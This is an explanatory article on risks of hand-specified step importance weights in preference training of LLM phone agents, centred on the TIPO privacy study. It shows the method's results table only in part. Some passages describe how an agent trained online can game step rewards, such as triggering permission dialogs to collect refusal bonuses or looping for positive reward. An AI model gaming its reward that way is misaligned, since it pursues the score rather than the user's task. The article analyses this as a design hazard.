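# Risks of hand-specified step importance weights in agent preference training

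## How agents are trained from preferences

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions. A language model reads an instruction and a description of the current situation, picks an action such as a tap or a web search, receives the result, and picks again. Preference training is one way to improve such an agent without writing down what good behaviour is. A designer collects pairs of attempts at the same task, marks the better attempt in each pair, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Each mark applies to a whole attempt, which may contain dozens of actions, most of which have little to do with why the attempt was better or worse. Some designers therefore give each action a number that sets how much it counts in training. This number is a hand-specified step weight if it comes from a rule or table the designer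 wrote rather than from data on outcomes.

The example throughout is a phone assistant that runs errands in apps. Its user says "book a table for two on Friday" and wants to share as little personal data as possible. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training a phone agent for similar privacy-minded users.

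### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving feedback, describes an errand like this as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard version. At each moment the world is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. A *step* is one action together with the state in which the agent takes it, and a *trajectory*, written τ, is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt. The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each possible action a probability in every state.

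The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 1 when it completes the booking at its thirtieth step, and nothing before then. The return, counted from the first step, is about 0.75 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.05 with γ = 0.9, so a small change in γ can nearly erase a late reward. Preference training of language models usually omits the discount (γ = 1).

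A state is Markov if it and the current action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next. A phone screen does not meet that condition, because a "booking confirmed" page looks the same whether or not the assistant gave the app access to the user's location ten steps earlier. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate screens, therefore separate the hidden state of the device (app memory, files, network) from what the agent observes, and let the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions. For a language-model agent, the working definition of a state is the instruction plus everything the agent has done and seen so far. This means that two trajectories that differ in a single early action never share a state again, even if every later screen is identical.

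In practice, designers trim the history to fit the model's input. For example, *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) defines the state as the current observation plus the recent interactions. By the end of an errand, an assistant trained this way may have no record in its input of which permissions it granted at the start.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

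It is hard to write a reward for "book the table without giving away more than necessary", but much easier to judge which of two recordings the user would prefer. A *preference pair* records that judgment as two trajectories, or two steps, for the same task, with one marked as preferred.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural-network agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. The contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and judgements on under 1% of the agent's interactions were enough to train complex behaviour.

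To turn such answers into something a program can learn from, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Each trajectory has a hidden score R, here the plain sum of the rewards of its steps, and the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depends on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

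Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess predict who wins in the same way. The model also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but tired contractors do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability below 95% however large the gap.

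### The DPO loss

The older recipe has two stages. First the designer fits a reward model to the preference pairs, and then a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to score well on that model, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy, the *reference policy*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two stages collapse into one. For any reward function there is a formula for the best policy under that penalty. Turning the formula around expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it. That method is DPO. For a preferred trajectory τ⁺ and a rejected trajectory τ⁻, the loss is

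$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the policy in training, θ are its adjustable parameters, and π_ref is the reference policy. Each logarithm is a *log-ratio*, which is positive where the policy makes something more likely than the reference policy does and negative where it makes it less likely. The number β comes from the drift penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The function σ turns the difference into a probability that the preferred trajectory wins. The negative logarithm of that probability is small when the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

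A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's own actions. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, who applied DPO to agents, mask out the text that comes from the environment, since the agent did not choose it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. (Why this remains legitimate when the agent acts many times, and not once, takes a derivation of its own.)

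Consider an invented pair of very short errands, partway through training.

| Step | Preferred action | Reference → policy | Log-ratio | Rejected action | Reference → policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the restaurant app | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | Open the restaurant app | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | Refuse location access | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.693 | Grant location access | 0.80 → 0.60 | −0.288 |
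| 3 | Book the table | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | Book the table | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | Log out | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.405 | Close the app, still logged in | 0.90 → 0.85 | −0.057 |
| Sum | | | 1.099 | | | −0.345 |

The difference between the sums is 1.444. Song and colleagues used β = 0.1 in two of their three test environments. With that value, the bracket is 0.144, σ gives 0.536, and the loss is 0.624. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference were the same and every log-ratio was zero, so the policy has made a little progress. With β = 0.5, which they used in the third environment, and the same probabilities, σ gives 0.673 and the loss is 0.396.

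The next update pushes up the log-probability of every action in the left-hand trajectory and pushes down that of every action in the right-hand one. Every push is scaled by the same factor, which is β times the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong ranking (here 0.1 × 0.464). Opening the app occurs in the same state on both sides, so its two pushes cancel exactly. The pushes on booking the table do not cancel exactly, because the histories have already diverged. The update makes booking more likely after a refusal and less likely after a grant, although the user has no complaint about the booking in either case. The two states are similar inputs to a neural network, so these pushes probably mostly offset each other, but the loss does not guarantee this.

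### Three training set-ups

Song and colleagues' method, ETO, compares whole trajectories. It first trains a base agent to imitate expert recordings, then has the agent attempt the same tasks. When an attempt earns less reward than the expert's, ETO pairs it with the expert recording, so no human has to judge the pairs. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, ETO raised the average reward on unfamiliar task variations from 53.0 for imitation alone to 65.0. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on about 21,000 pairs of whole trajectories, which a language model ranked for logic, accuracy and overall quality.

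A second set-up compares steps. In Step-DPO, a mathematical reasoning method described in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), the two sides of a pair share a correct beginning, but the next step is right in one and wrong in the other. The loss is still ordinary DPO. For agents, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, follow an expert trajectory up to some step, let the agent act from there, and estimate how good each action is by playing the task out five times and averaging the results. If the agent's action scores clearly worse than the expert's and its attempt also ends worse, the two continuations become a pair. "Step-level" is a slightly loose name, since the loss covers everything from the disputed step to the end, not just that one action.

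It is not settled whether the finer comparison helps. Xiong and colleagues report an average score of 69.4 across their test environments, against 66.4 for ETO. When Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, ran both methods on a newer 7-billion-parameter model, they got 63.8 and 63.5, a gap smaller than the variation between random seeds. Their explanation is that a handful of play-outs per step gives a noisy estimate, while comparing whole trajectories is steadier but obscures which steps deserve credit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that optimising individual steps too hard can damage overall coherence.

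In the third set-up, which uses no pairs, the agent acts, collects rewards, updates its policy and acts again. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form in which the agent receives one reward for completing the task and may also receive smaller rewards for progress at individual steps. The phone assistant might earn 1 for the booking and 0.2 each time it refuses a permission. Early attempts at this kind of training were fragile. In 2024 results from Song and colleagues, a standard algorithm called PPO scored 22.1 on familiar household tasks where plain imitation scored 60.0. By 2026, however, most leading screen-operating agents used PPO or a relative of it, according to Hu and colleagues.

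The third set-up is *online* training, in which the agent learns from trajectories it produces as it trains. The first two are normally *offline*, meaning that the policy learns from a fixed set of existing trajectories. The distinction depends on the source of the data, not the loss. ETO collects new failures between rounds, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) trains with DPO on responses from a copy of the model that it refreshes every *s* updates, so *s* = 1 is fully online. This matters for step weights because an online agent can find an unforeseen way of earning step rewards, such as triggering permission requests in order to refuse them, and the next update will reinforce it. A fixed dataset contains only recorded behaviour, though a policy trained on it may still behave oddly in situations the recordings do not cover.

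### The credit assignment problem

Real errands take more than four steps. Lin and colleagues' recordings average about 27 steps, and Hu and colleagues give 50 to 200 as the typical range for screen tasks. A user might prefer one 30-step booking to another because of just two steps, the location request and the logout. The preference label records which trajectory is better, but not that the other 28 steps had no effect on the preference.

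The *credit assignment problem* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Online training also has this problem whenever the only reward comes at the end. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, Zhang (2026) points out that one wrong tool call at the third turn then receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail reward than in a single-turn task.

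Uniform treatment can still work given many varied pairs. Granting location access keeps turning up on the rejected side, while scrolling through restaurants turns up on both, so the pushes on scrolling average out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that DPO does perform some credit assignment of this kind without any added mechanism. But this takes many pairs, and in some datasets no number is enough. If every careful recording both refuses location access and logs out, and every careless one does neither, then a score gap of 2 is consistent with a user who cares equally about both, only about location, or only about logging out. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to collect pairs in which one action occurs without the other.

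Hidden state makes the problem worse because it can make it impossible to determine from logs alone whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical logs of text, actions and rewards, although the action helps in one and hurts in the other.

The alternatives are to replay tasks from intermediate steps, which takes computing time and needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, or to train another model to estimate each step's contribution. The designer of the phone assistant has an easier option, which is to assign larger weights, before training starts, to the *critical steps*, those at which a different action would have changed the outcome. Anyone who has thought even briefly about privacy can name these steps, or at least believes they can.

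## What a step weight is and what it can mean

A hand-specified step weight is the output of a function that the designer writes before training starts:

$$w_t = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The function f takes the situation and the action at step t and returns a number, and training cannot change f. In a preference pair, f may also take the action at the matching point in the other run. Some designers let f depend on position alone, so that the weight decays over time. A number obtained by replaying the task to verify that a step is critical is not a hand-specified weight, because it depends on outcomes. The privacy scores of Lin and colleagues are hand-specified, even though a language model helps to apply them. The model only recognises when two differently worded actions have the same intent, and the designers' own rules set the score for that intent.

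### Where the number enters

The definition leaves open where in the training objective the number goes. There are four possible places.

One is inside the preference comparison. Write ρ_t for the log-ratio of step t, with a plus for the preferred run and a minus for the rejected one. The weighted version of DPO multiplies each log-ratio by its weight before adding them up:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t w_t^+\rho_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^-\rho_t^-\Big]\Big)$$

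This changes the probability the loss assigns to the correct ranking, because a step with weight 3 now counts as much as three identical steps. Lin and colleagues put their privacy weights here.

The number can also multiply the loss itself. That requires a separate comparison for each step:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_t^+ - \rho_t^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here the weight leaves every predicted probability alone and sets how much a wrong prediction costs.

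In training without pairs, the designer can add the number to the reward for the step. The phone assistant's bonus of 0.2 for each refused permission is such a weight:

$$r'_t = r_t + w_t$$

Finally, the number can be a switch, m_t, which is 1 for a step that stays in the objective and 0 for a step that the designer removes:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t m_t^+\rho_t^+ - \sum_t m_t^-\rho_t^-\Big]\Big), \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

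Such masks are so common that it is easy to forget they are weights. Song and colleagues used one to exclude the environment's text from the loss.

A designer with no opinion about a step should enter 1 in the comparison, the loss or the mask, but 0 in the reward. This difference is easy to overlook when reusing a scoring table with another method. A table with a 1 in every row leaves DPO unchanged, but in online training it rewards the agent for every step, so the agent can get more reward by taking unnecessary steps.

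### Reward, advantage and importance

Suppose the designer scores "refuse location access" at 4. The score might mean that refusing is worth 4 in itself, that refusing is 4 units better than allowing access, or that the agent's choice at this step can change the outcome by 4 units. These are separate quantities in reinforcement learning.

Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards, and let Q\*(s, a) be the total if the agent takes action a in s and then acts as well as possible. The *reward* r(s, a) is what the step yields on the spot. The *advantage* compares the action with the best one available:

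$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It is zero for the best action and negative for all others. *Importance* has no single agreed formula, but a natural one is the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Opening a permissions dialog is a good test of the difference, because it achieves nothing in itself but affects what the agent can achieve later. In an invented errand, an agent booking a restaurant has two options at each of four points. It first scrolls through the restaurants or uses the search box, which makes no difference. It then opens the app's permissions dialog or skips it, which leaves location access on. If it opens the dialog, it refuses or allows location access. Finally, it confirms or abandons the booking. A confirmed booking is worth 10 to the user with location access off and 6 with it on, and nothing else has any value.

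| Action | Reward | Advantage | Importance of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll through the restaurants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the dialog | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Skip the dialog | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Refuse location access | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Allow location access | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Confirm, access off | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Confirm, access on | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Opening the dialog and scrolling earn the same reward. They also have the same advantage, and differ only in how much the agent loses by doing something else. Importance distinguishes the dialog step from scrolling, but it is 4 whether the agent opens the dialog or skips it, because importance is a property of the situation, not of the action. It also depends on which alternatives the designer considers. If the agent could abandon the errand at any point, every step before the confirmation, including scrolling, would have an importance of 10.

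These figures also hold only if the agent acts well after the step. If an agent opens the dialog and then taps "allow" only 80% of the time, opening leads to an average of 6.8 and skipping leads to 6, so the choice makes a difference of only 0.8. The step becomes decisive once the agent has learned what to do in the dialog, but a hand-specified weight does not change. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of measured scores in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that methods that score a step by play-outs often treat the result as a reward for that step, although it also depends on how the run is likely to continue.

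### Which reading fits human judgements

The Bradley-Terry model in its usual form assumes that people compare runs by their summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is wrong for segments, which are short stretches of a run. In one of its examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. The second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet and the second has lost some for the scrape, so a summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, though hardly anyone would.

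Their alternative uses *regret*, the total amount by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, and the model keeps the Bradley-Terry form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The difference between summed reward and regret also matters with unlimited data. In a task where the agent receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step to +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. The added amounts cancel when two segments of equal length are compared, so the two tasks can't be distinguished from preferences based on summed reward, however many are collected. They can be distinguished from preferences based on regret, and Knox and colleagues prove that an exhaustive set of these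 preferences determines which policies are best.

They then tested both models on people. Online workers learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, with $50 for reaching the destination, a $50 loss for hitting a sheep, and small costs along the way. After excluding workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for coin-flipping, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer people chose. Regret describes people better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar app. For similar reasons, *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, which counts expected future reward but needs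 fewer assumptions than regret does.

How the labels were produced may matter as much as human psychology. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) built a training method on the regret model and tested it on human preferences over simulated robots. It scored 109.1 on a hopping-robot dataset, against 88.6 for a method that first learns a reward, but on a walking-robot dataset it scored 48.3 against the other method's 71.6. The researchers suggest that it did worse there because one person had labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance. The annotators in Lin and colleagues' recordings also followed written rules, playing privacy-minded and convenience-minded users, so regret may not describe their labels.

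For whole errands, the choice of model can seem not to matter. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that the two models coincide when the runs start in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance. In the invented errand, a run that opens the dialog and refuses has a reward of 10 and summed advantages of 0, while a run that opens it and allows has a reward of 6 and summed advantages of −4. The difference is 4 on both measures.

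The two readings no longer agree once the weights are unequal. If the choice in the dialog has a weight of 3, weighting the rewards leaves the gap at 4, because neither choice earns an immediate reward, but weighting the advantages triples it to 12.

In DPO it is the advantage that the weight multiplies. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q\** that, for the ideal policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

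where V\* now includes the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The right-hand side is the immediate reward plus the change in prospects, which makes it an advantage. (The derivation covers text generation, where the next state follows with certainty from the action. A phone is less predictable.) This has an awkward consequence for designers who think of their weights as importance. With two options, the gap between their advantages already equals the importance of the step. A fully trained policy has therefore taken the importance into account, and multiplying by it again counts it twice. The case for the weight has to rest on what happens earlier, while the policy is still learning and its log-ratios are close to zero everywhere.

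### What goes wrong when the readings mix

The best-studied confusion is between advantage and reward. If people judge by regret but the designer fits a summed-reward model to their answers, the fitted numbers estimate advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an agent then uses those estimates as rewards.

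Using advantage estimates as rewards causes no problems if the estimates are perfect. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the most reward an agent can collect from any state onwards is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. Learning also becomes easier, because the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action.

In practice, the estimates are slightly off zero, and the errors add up over a long task. If some loop of actions that returns to its starting state has a positive total, the agent gets the most reward by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, it does best by finishing, even in tasks where it ought to keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 experiments in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that collected the estimates as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The results differed in only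 75 runs, so mistaking the estimates for rewards is usually harmless. In 73 of those runs, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task to the training comparisons reduces the problem by pulling the best estimates towards zero, but does not remove it.

Hand-written tables are more prone to this problem than learned estimates because designers tend to write positive scores. "Refuse 0, allow −4" and "refuse 4, allow 0" express the same comparison, but they differ as rewards. The first table never gives a positive reward, while the second gives an agent 4 for every dialog it refuses, so its total grows with the number of dialogs. According to Knox and colleagues, chat models mostly avoided this problem because their training treats each reply as a separate task, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is the correct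 use of an advantage. That does not protect an agent that adds up scores over 50 steps.

Using importance as a reward is worse, because importance does not distinguish good actions from bad. In the invented errand, the agent would receive 4 for either choice about the dialog and another 4 for either choice inside it. An agent that opens the dialog and allows access would then have 14 by the time it confirms, while one that skips the dialog would have 10, even though the user is indifferent between the two courses of action.

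The opposite error is to score each action on its own merits and use the score as a multiplier. A designer who asks "does this action protect privacy?" will give the highest score to refusing and logging out, and zero to opening a dialog. Multiplying the dialog step by zero inside the comparison removes it from the objective. The agent is then trained on what to tap in the dialog but not on opening it, unless learning from other steps happens to carry over.

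### Helping the agent learn, or telling it what to value

Designers use weights for two purposes that look identical in the code. A weight can be a *learning aid*, which helps the agent learn the intended preference from a limited number of preference pairs that already contain it. It can also be a *statement of value*, which adds a preference missing from the pairs.

In the earlier dataset, refusing location access and logging out always occur together. Weighting both actions above scrolling is a learning aid, since more varied runs would eventually justify that weighting. But a designer who weights the refusal three times as heavily as the logout is making a value judgment, because the preference pairs in that dataset give no evidence about which of the two matters more.

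One test of whether a weight is only a learning aid is that it should make no difference to the final policy, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit all of it. A factor on the loss passes if the model can fit every step's comparison separately, because multiplying a term by a positive number does not move its minimum. A factor inside the comparison generally fails, even if the designer intended it as an aid, because it changes the probabilities that the loss fits. Hejna and colleagues deliberately use an inside factor as an aid, multiplying all the log-probabilities of the rejected segment by a number between 0 and 1. With few pairs, many policies fit the preferences equally well, and they use the factor to favour those that stay close to recorded behaviour, not to treat bad behaviour as less important.

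Lin and colleagues present their weights as a learning aid too, arguing that the agent needs help to notice a few privacy-relevant actions among many neutral ones. But their rules score actions by category. When two protective actions receive different scores, the rules rank them in a way that whole-run labels cannot.

Whether a step weight has failed depends on its purpose. Suppose the trained phone agent refuses permissions that the privacy-minded users in the recordings used to grant. If the weight was meant as a learning aid, it has distorted the preference it was supposed to convey, and testing the agent on held-out recordings will show this. If the weight was meant as a statement of value, the designer may have wanted the extra refusals. In that case the recordings are the wrong standard, and only the user can say whether the statement was true.

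### Equal weights are also a choice

A designer who distrusts all this and might prefer to weight everything equally would still have to choose whether to give equal weight to steps, words or whole runs, because these options conflict when runs differ in length.

Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, measured the conflict in online training. They used GRPO, a method in which the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets credit or blame based on how its outcome compares with the group's average. To keep the model's input short, many systems store each turn of an attempt as a separate training example. In one pair of attempts at a household task in ALFWorld, a text simulation, one attempt succeeded in 14 turns with 1,663 tokens (word pieces) of output, and the other failed in 50 turns with 6,446 tokens. These lengths determine how much each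 attempt counts, even though nobody chose the weights. If every token counts equally, the failure supplies 79.5% of the training objective. If the system also computes the average outcome over turns, the failure makes up 78.1% of that average, so one success and one failure look like a success rate of 22%.

Their correction counts each attempt once in the average and gives each attempt the same total weight in the objective. With eight attempts per task and 150 updates, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 73.4% to 82.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 74.2% to 81.2% for one with 3 billion. Two further runs of each version of the larger model averaged 70.3% without the correction and 86.3% with it.

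Correcting only the average lowered the success rate to 38.3% in the smaller model and 61.7% in the larger. The example pair suggests that the two distortions had been offsetting each other. With the distorted average of 0.22, the success receives 0.78 on each of 14 turns and the failure loses 0.22 on each of 50, so the totals nearly cancel. With the correct average of 0.5, the success receives 7 in total and the failure loses 25, so the blame far exceeds the credit. The training logs of Zhang and colleagues show average pushes with the signs expected from this arithmetic.

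The correction does not help in every environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where failed attempts are not reliably longer than successful ones, success rose from 65.6% to 70.3% in the smaller model and fell from 64.8% to 57.0% in the larger. These differences may be noise, because the uncorrected smaller model scored only about 47% in two additional runs, although the evaluation settings also differed slightly. The ALFWorld result is firmer, and it comes from an environment where failed attempts tend to be longer.

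AsyncWebRL, a 2026 method for web agents that Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own, deliberately makes an attempt's total weight proportional to its length, so that long failures affect training more and the agent learns to finish efficiently. This weighting is, or is close to, a value judgment about wasted time.

Equal weight per run has its own drawback, because it gives steps unequal weight. One turn of the 50-turn attempt counts for 1/50 of a run, while one turn of the 14-turn attempt counts for 1/14, more than three times as much. On phone errands, the privacy-minded run is often longer because changing settings and logging out take extra steps. Each of those protective steps then counts for less than a step in the careless run.

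## A phone agent trained with hand-scored privacy steps

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues published Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization (TIPO), a method that tries to correct this kind of dilution by hand. TIPO uses a scoring table of privacy-relevant actions to compute a weight for each step, then trains a phone agent on pairs of runs with those weights in the loss. It is the clearest case so far of hand-specified weights in agent preference training, and the study is small enough to check closely.

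### Two personas and 151 errands

The study reduces privacy attitudes to two personas. A *privacy-first* user wants the agent to refuse optional permissions, turn off tracking and log out afterwards. A *utility-first* user wants it to accept the default settings and finish quickly. Eight annotators role-played these users on phones, working about 40 hours each. They recorded 151 tasks, including purchases, payments, backups and reservations, once per persona, which produced 302 trajectories and about 8,200 steps. A second annotator checked that every recording followed the rules for its persona, and each pair of recordings had to contain at least one action that distinguished the two personas.

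Both recordings complete the task, so the preference concerns only how the agent does it. If the agent's input describes a privacy-first user, the privacy-first recording is preferred and the other is rejected. These labels are swapped for a utility-first user.

The agent is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots and text. It acts as a planner, writing the next step in words, such as "tap the search bar", and a separate executor carries it out. Before preference training, the agent learns to imitate the recordings.

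The two runs in a pair rarely have the same length, so Lin and colleagues pad the shorter one with a placeholder called "no_action" until the lengths match. A language model helps find where the runs diverge, and a person checks the result. Each step in one run is then paired with a step or a placeholder in the other.

### From a scoring table to a weight

TIPO keeps the weight inside the preference comparison but gives each pair of aligned steps a comparison of its own. Before weighting, the quantity to be compared is

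$$z_t = \beta\,(\rho_t^+ - \rho_t^-)$$

where ρ is again the log-ratio of an action. The weight comes from the difference between the scores of the two actions:

$$\Delta s_t = \text{Score}(s_t^+) - \text{Score}(s_t^-), \qquad w_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta s_t}{\Delta_{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here Δ_max is the largest score difference, and clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The exponent κ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest-scoring differences. (The original paper writes it as γ.) A gate m_t then handles the placeholders. It is 0 when the preferred side of the pair is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. The loss for one pair of steps is

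$$L_t = -\log\sigma(m_t\,w_t\,z_t)$$

The scores have to depend on the persona. If refusing a permission always scored above granting it, the difference would be negative whenever the utility-first recording was preferred, and clipping would remove the training signal. Lin and colleagues call the difference "persona-aware", but they do not publish the scores or the values of κ, Δ_max and β. They refer to an appendix for the detailed rules, but the paper does not include one. In the abstract, they promise to release the code and data later.

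The following scores are therefore invented. The user is privacy-first, and the largest difference in the table is 4.

| Aligned step | Preferred action (score) | Rejected action (score) | Difference | Weight, κ = 1 | Weight, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Refuse (2) | Grant (−2) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| End of the errand | Log out (1) | Placeholder (0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Finding a restaurant | Use the search box (0) | Scroll (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

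At the start of training, every z_t is 0, and the push on each preferred action is half of β times its weight. With β = 0.1 and κ = 2, that is 0.05 for the refusal, about 0.003 for the logout and 0 for the search. The refusal gets sixteen times the push of the logout, but would get only four times the push if κ were 1. Recordings that always contain both actions give no evidence for either ratio, so the ratio depends on the designer's choice of the exponent κ.

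No weight can be larger than 1, so TIPO does not amplify the refusal, although Lin and colleagues describe the weights as amplifying critical signals. The refusal counts exactly as much as it would in an unweighted comparison of single steps, and every other step counts less.

### Preferences the formula cannot pass on

In the restaurant row, the weight of 0 means the loss has no gradient, which is what the designer wants for scrolling. But the same happens with every difference that the table does not cover. Suppose the privacy-first annotator books as a guest, while the utility-first annotator signs in with a social media account. If the table scores "continue to booking" as 0 in both cases, the agent learns nothing from this difference, even if it appears in every pair of recordings. Preference training can then only teach preferences that the designer has already written into the table,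 using the pairs as examples.

The earlier imitation stage softens this limit somewhat, because the agent has seen whole recordings from each persona, guest bookings included.

Clipping discards a different kind of evidence, from pairs in which the preferred action scores lower than the rejected one. Suppose the privacy-first annotator grants location access because a delivery app cannot find the address without it, while the utility-first annotator refuses. The preferred action then scores 4 below the rejected one, and clipping sets the weight to 0. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of how phone agents answer permission requests, includes a similar case in which a careful user would let the clock app send notifications because its alarm cannot alert the user without them.

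Some safeguard is necessary here, because a negative weight would reverse the comparison and train the agent towards the rejected action. Clipping negative weights to zero prevents this, but the agent then learns only from steps where the annotators agree with the table, so recordings can't be used to correct the table. Using the absolute difference would have kept the other steps and trained the agent towards the annotators' choice.

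The gate also serves a good purpose, because without it the loss would reward the agent for producing "no_action", an artefact of the padding that no user ever wanted. But a placeholder on the preferred side shows that the preferred run did not do what the other run did. Suppose a utility-first user's recording ends at the booking confirmation, while the privacy-first recording continues with a logout. The difference indicates that logging out is unnecessary for this user, but the gate sets the comparison's weight to zero, even if the scoring table would have made it positive.

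The same can happen to privacy-first users when the careless run is longer because it saves the card details and shares the booking with friends. The careful run then has placeholders at those points, and the agent gets no direct signal against either action. Only the shorter run of a pair has placeholders, so each task with runs of unequal length loses this signal for one persona and keeps it for the other.

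For the persona that keeps the logout step, when the preferred action "log out" is paired with the placeholder "no_action", the loss makes logging out more likely and "no_action" less likely. The comparison omits the realistic alternative, which is closing the app while still logged in.

### What the training changed

Lin and colleagues compare TIPO with the untrained model, imitation alone, and five existing preference methods, including DPO. All the trained versions use the same data split and imitation stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training objective fairly well.

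The step success rate is the share of generated steps that match the recording, first in the type of action and then in meaning. It does not measure whether the agent finishes the task. Two further scores for each persona compare the agent's actions with the recorded ones. One covers protective actions, such as refusing a permission, and the other covers convenient actions that may expose personal data. *Compliance* is the average of the two scores that should be high, the privacy-first user's score for protective actions and the utility-first user's score for convenient ones. *Persona distinction* is the share of tasks on which the agent's two runs differ suitably when only the persona changes.

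| Training | Step success | Privacy-first: protective (higher is better) | Privacy-first: risky (lower is better) | Utility-first: convenient (higher is better) | Utility-first: protective (lower is better) | Compliance | Persona distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.29% | 16.13 | 88.89 | 65.31 | 78.57 | 40.72 | 48.15% |
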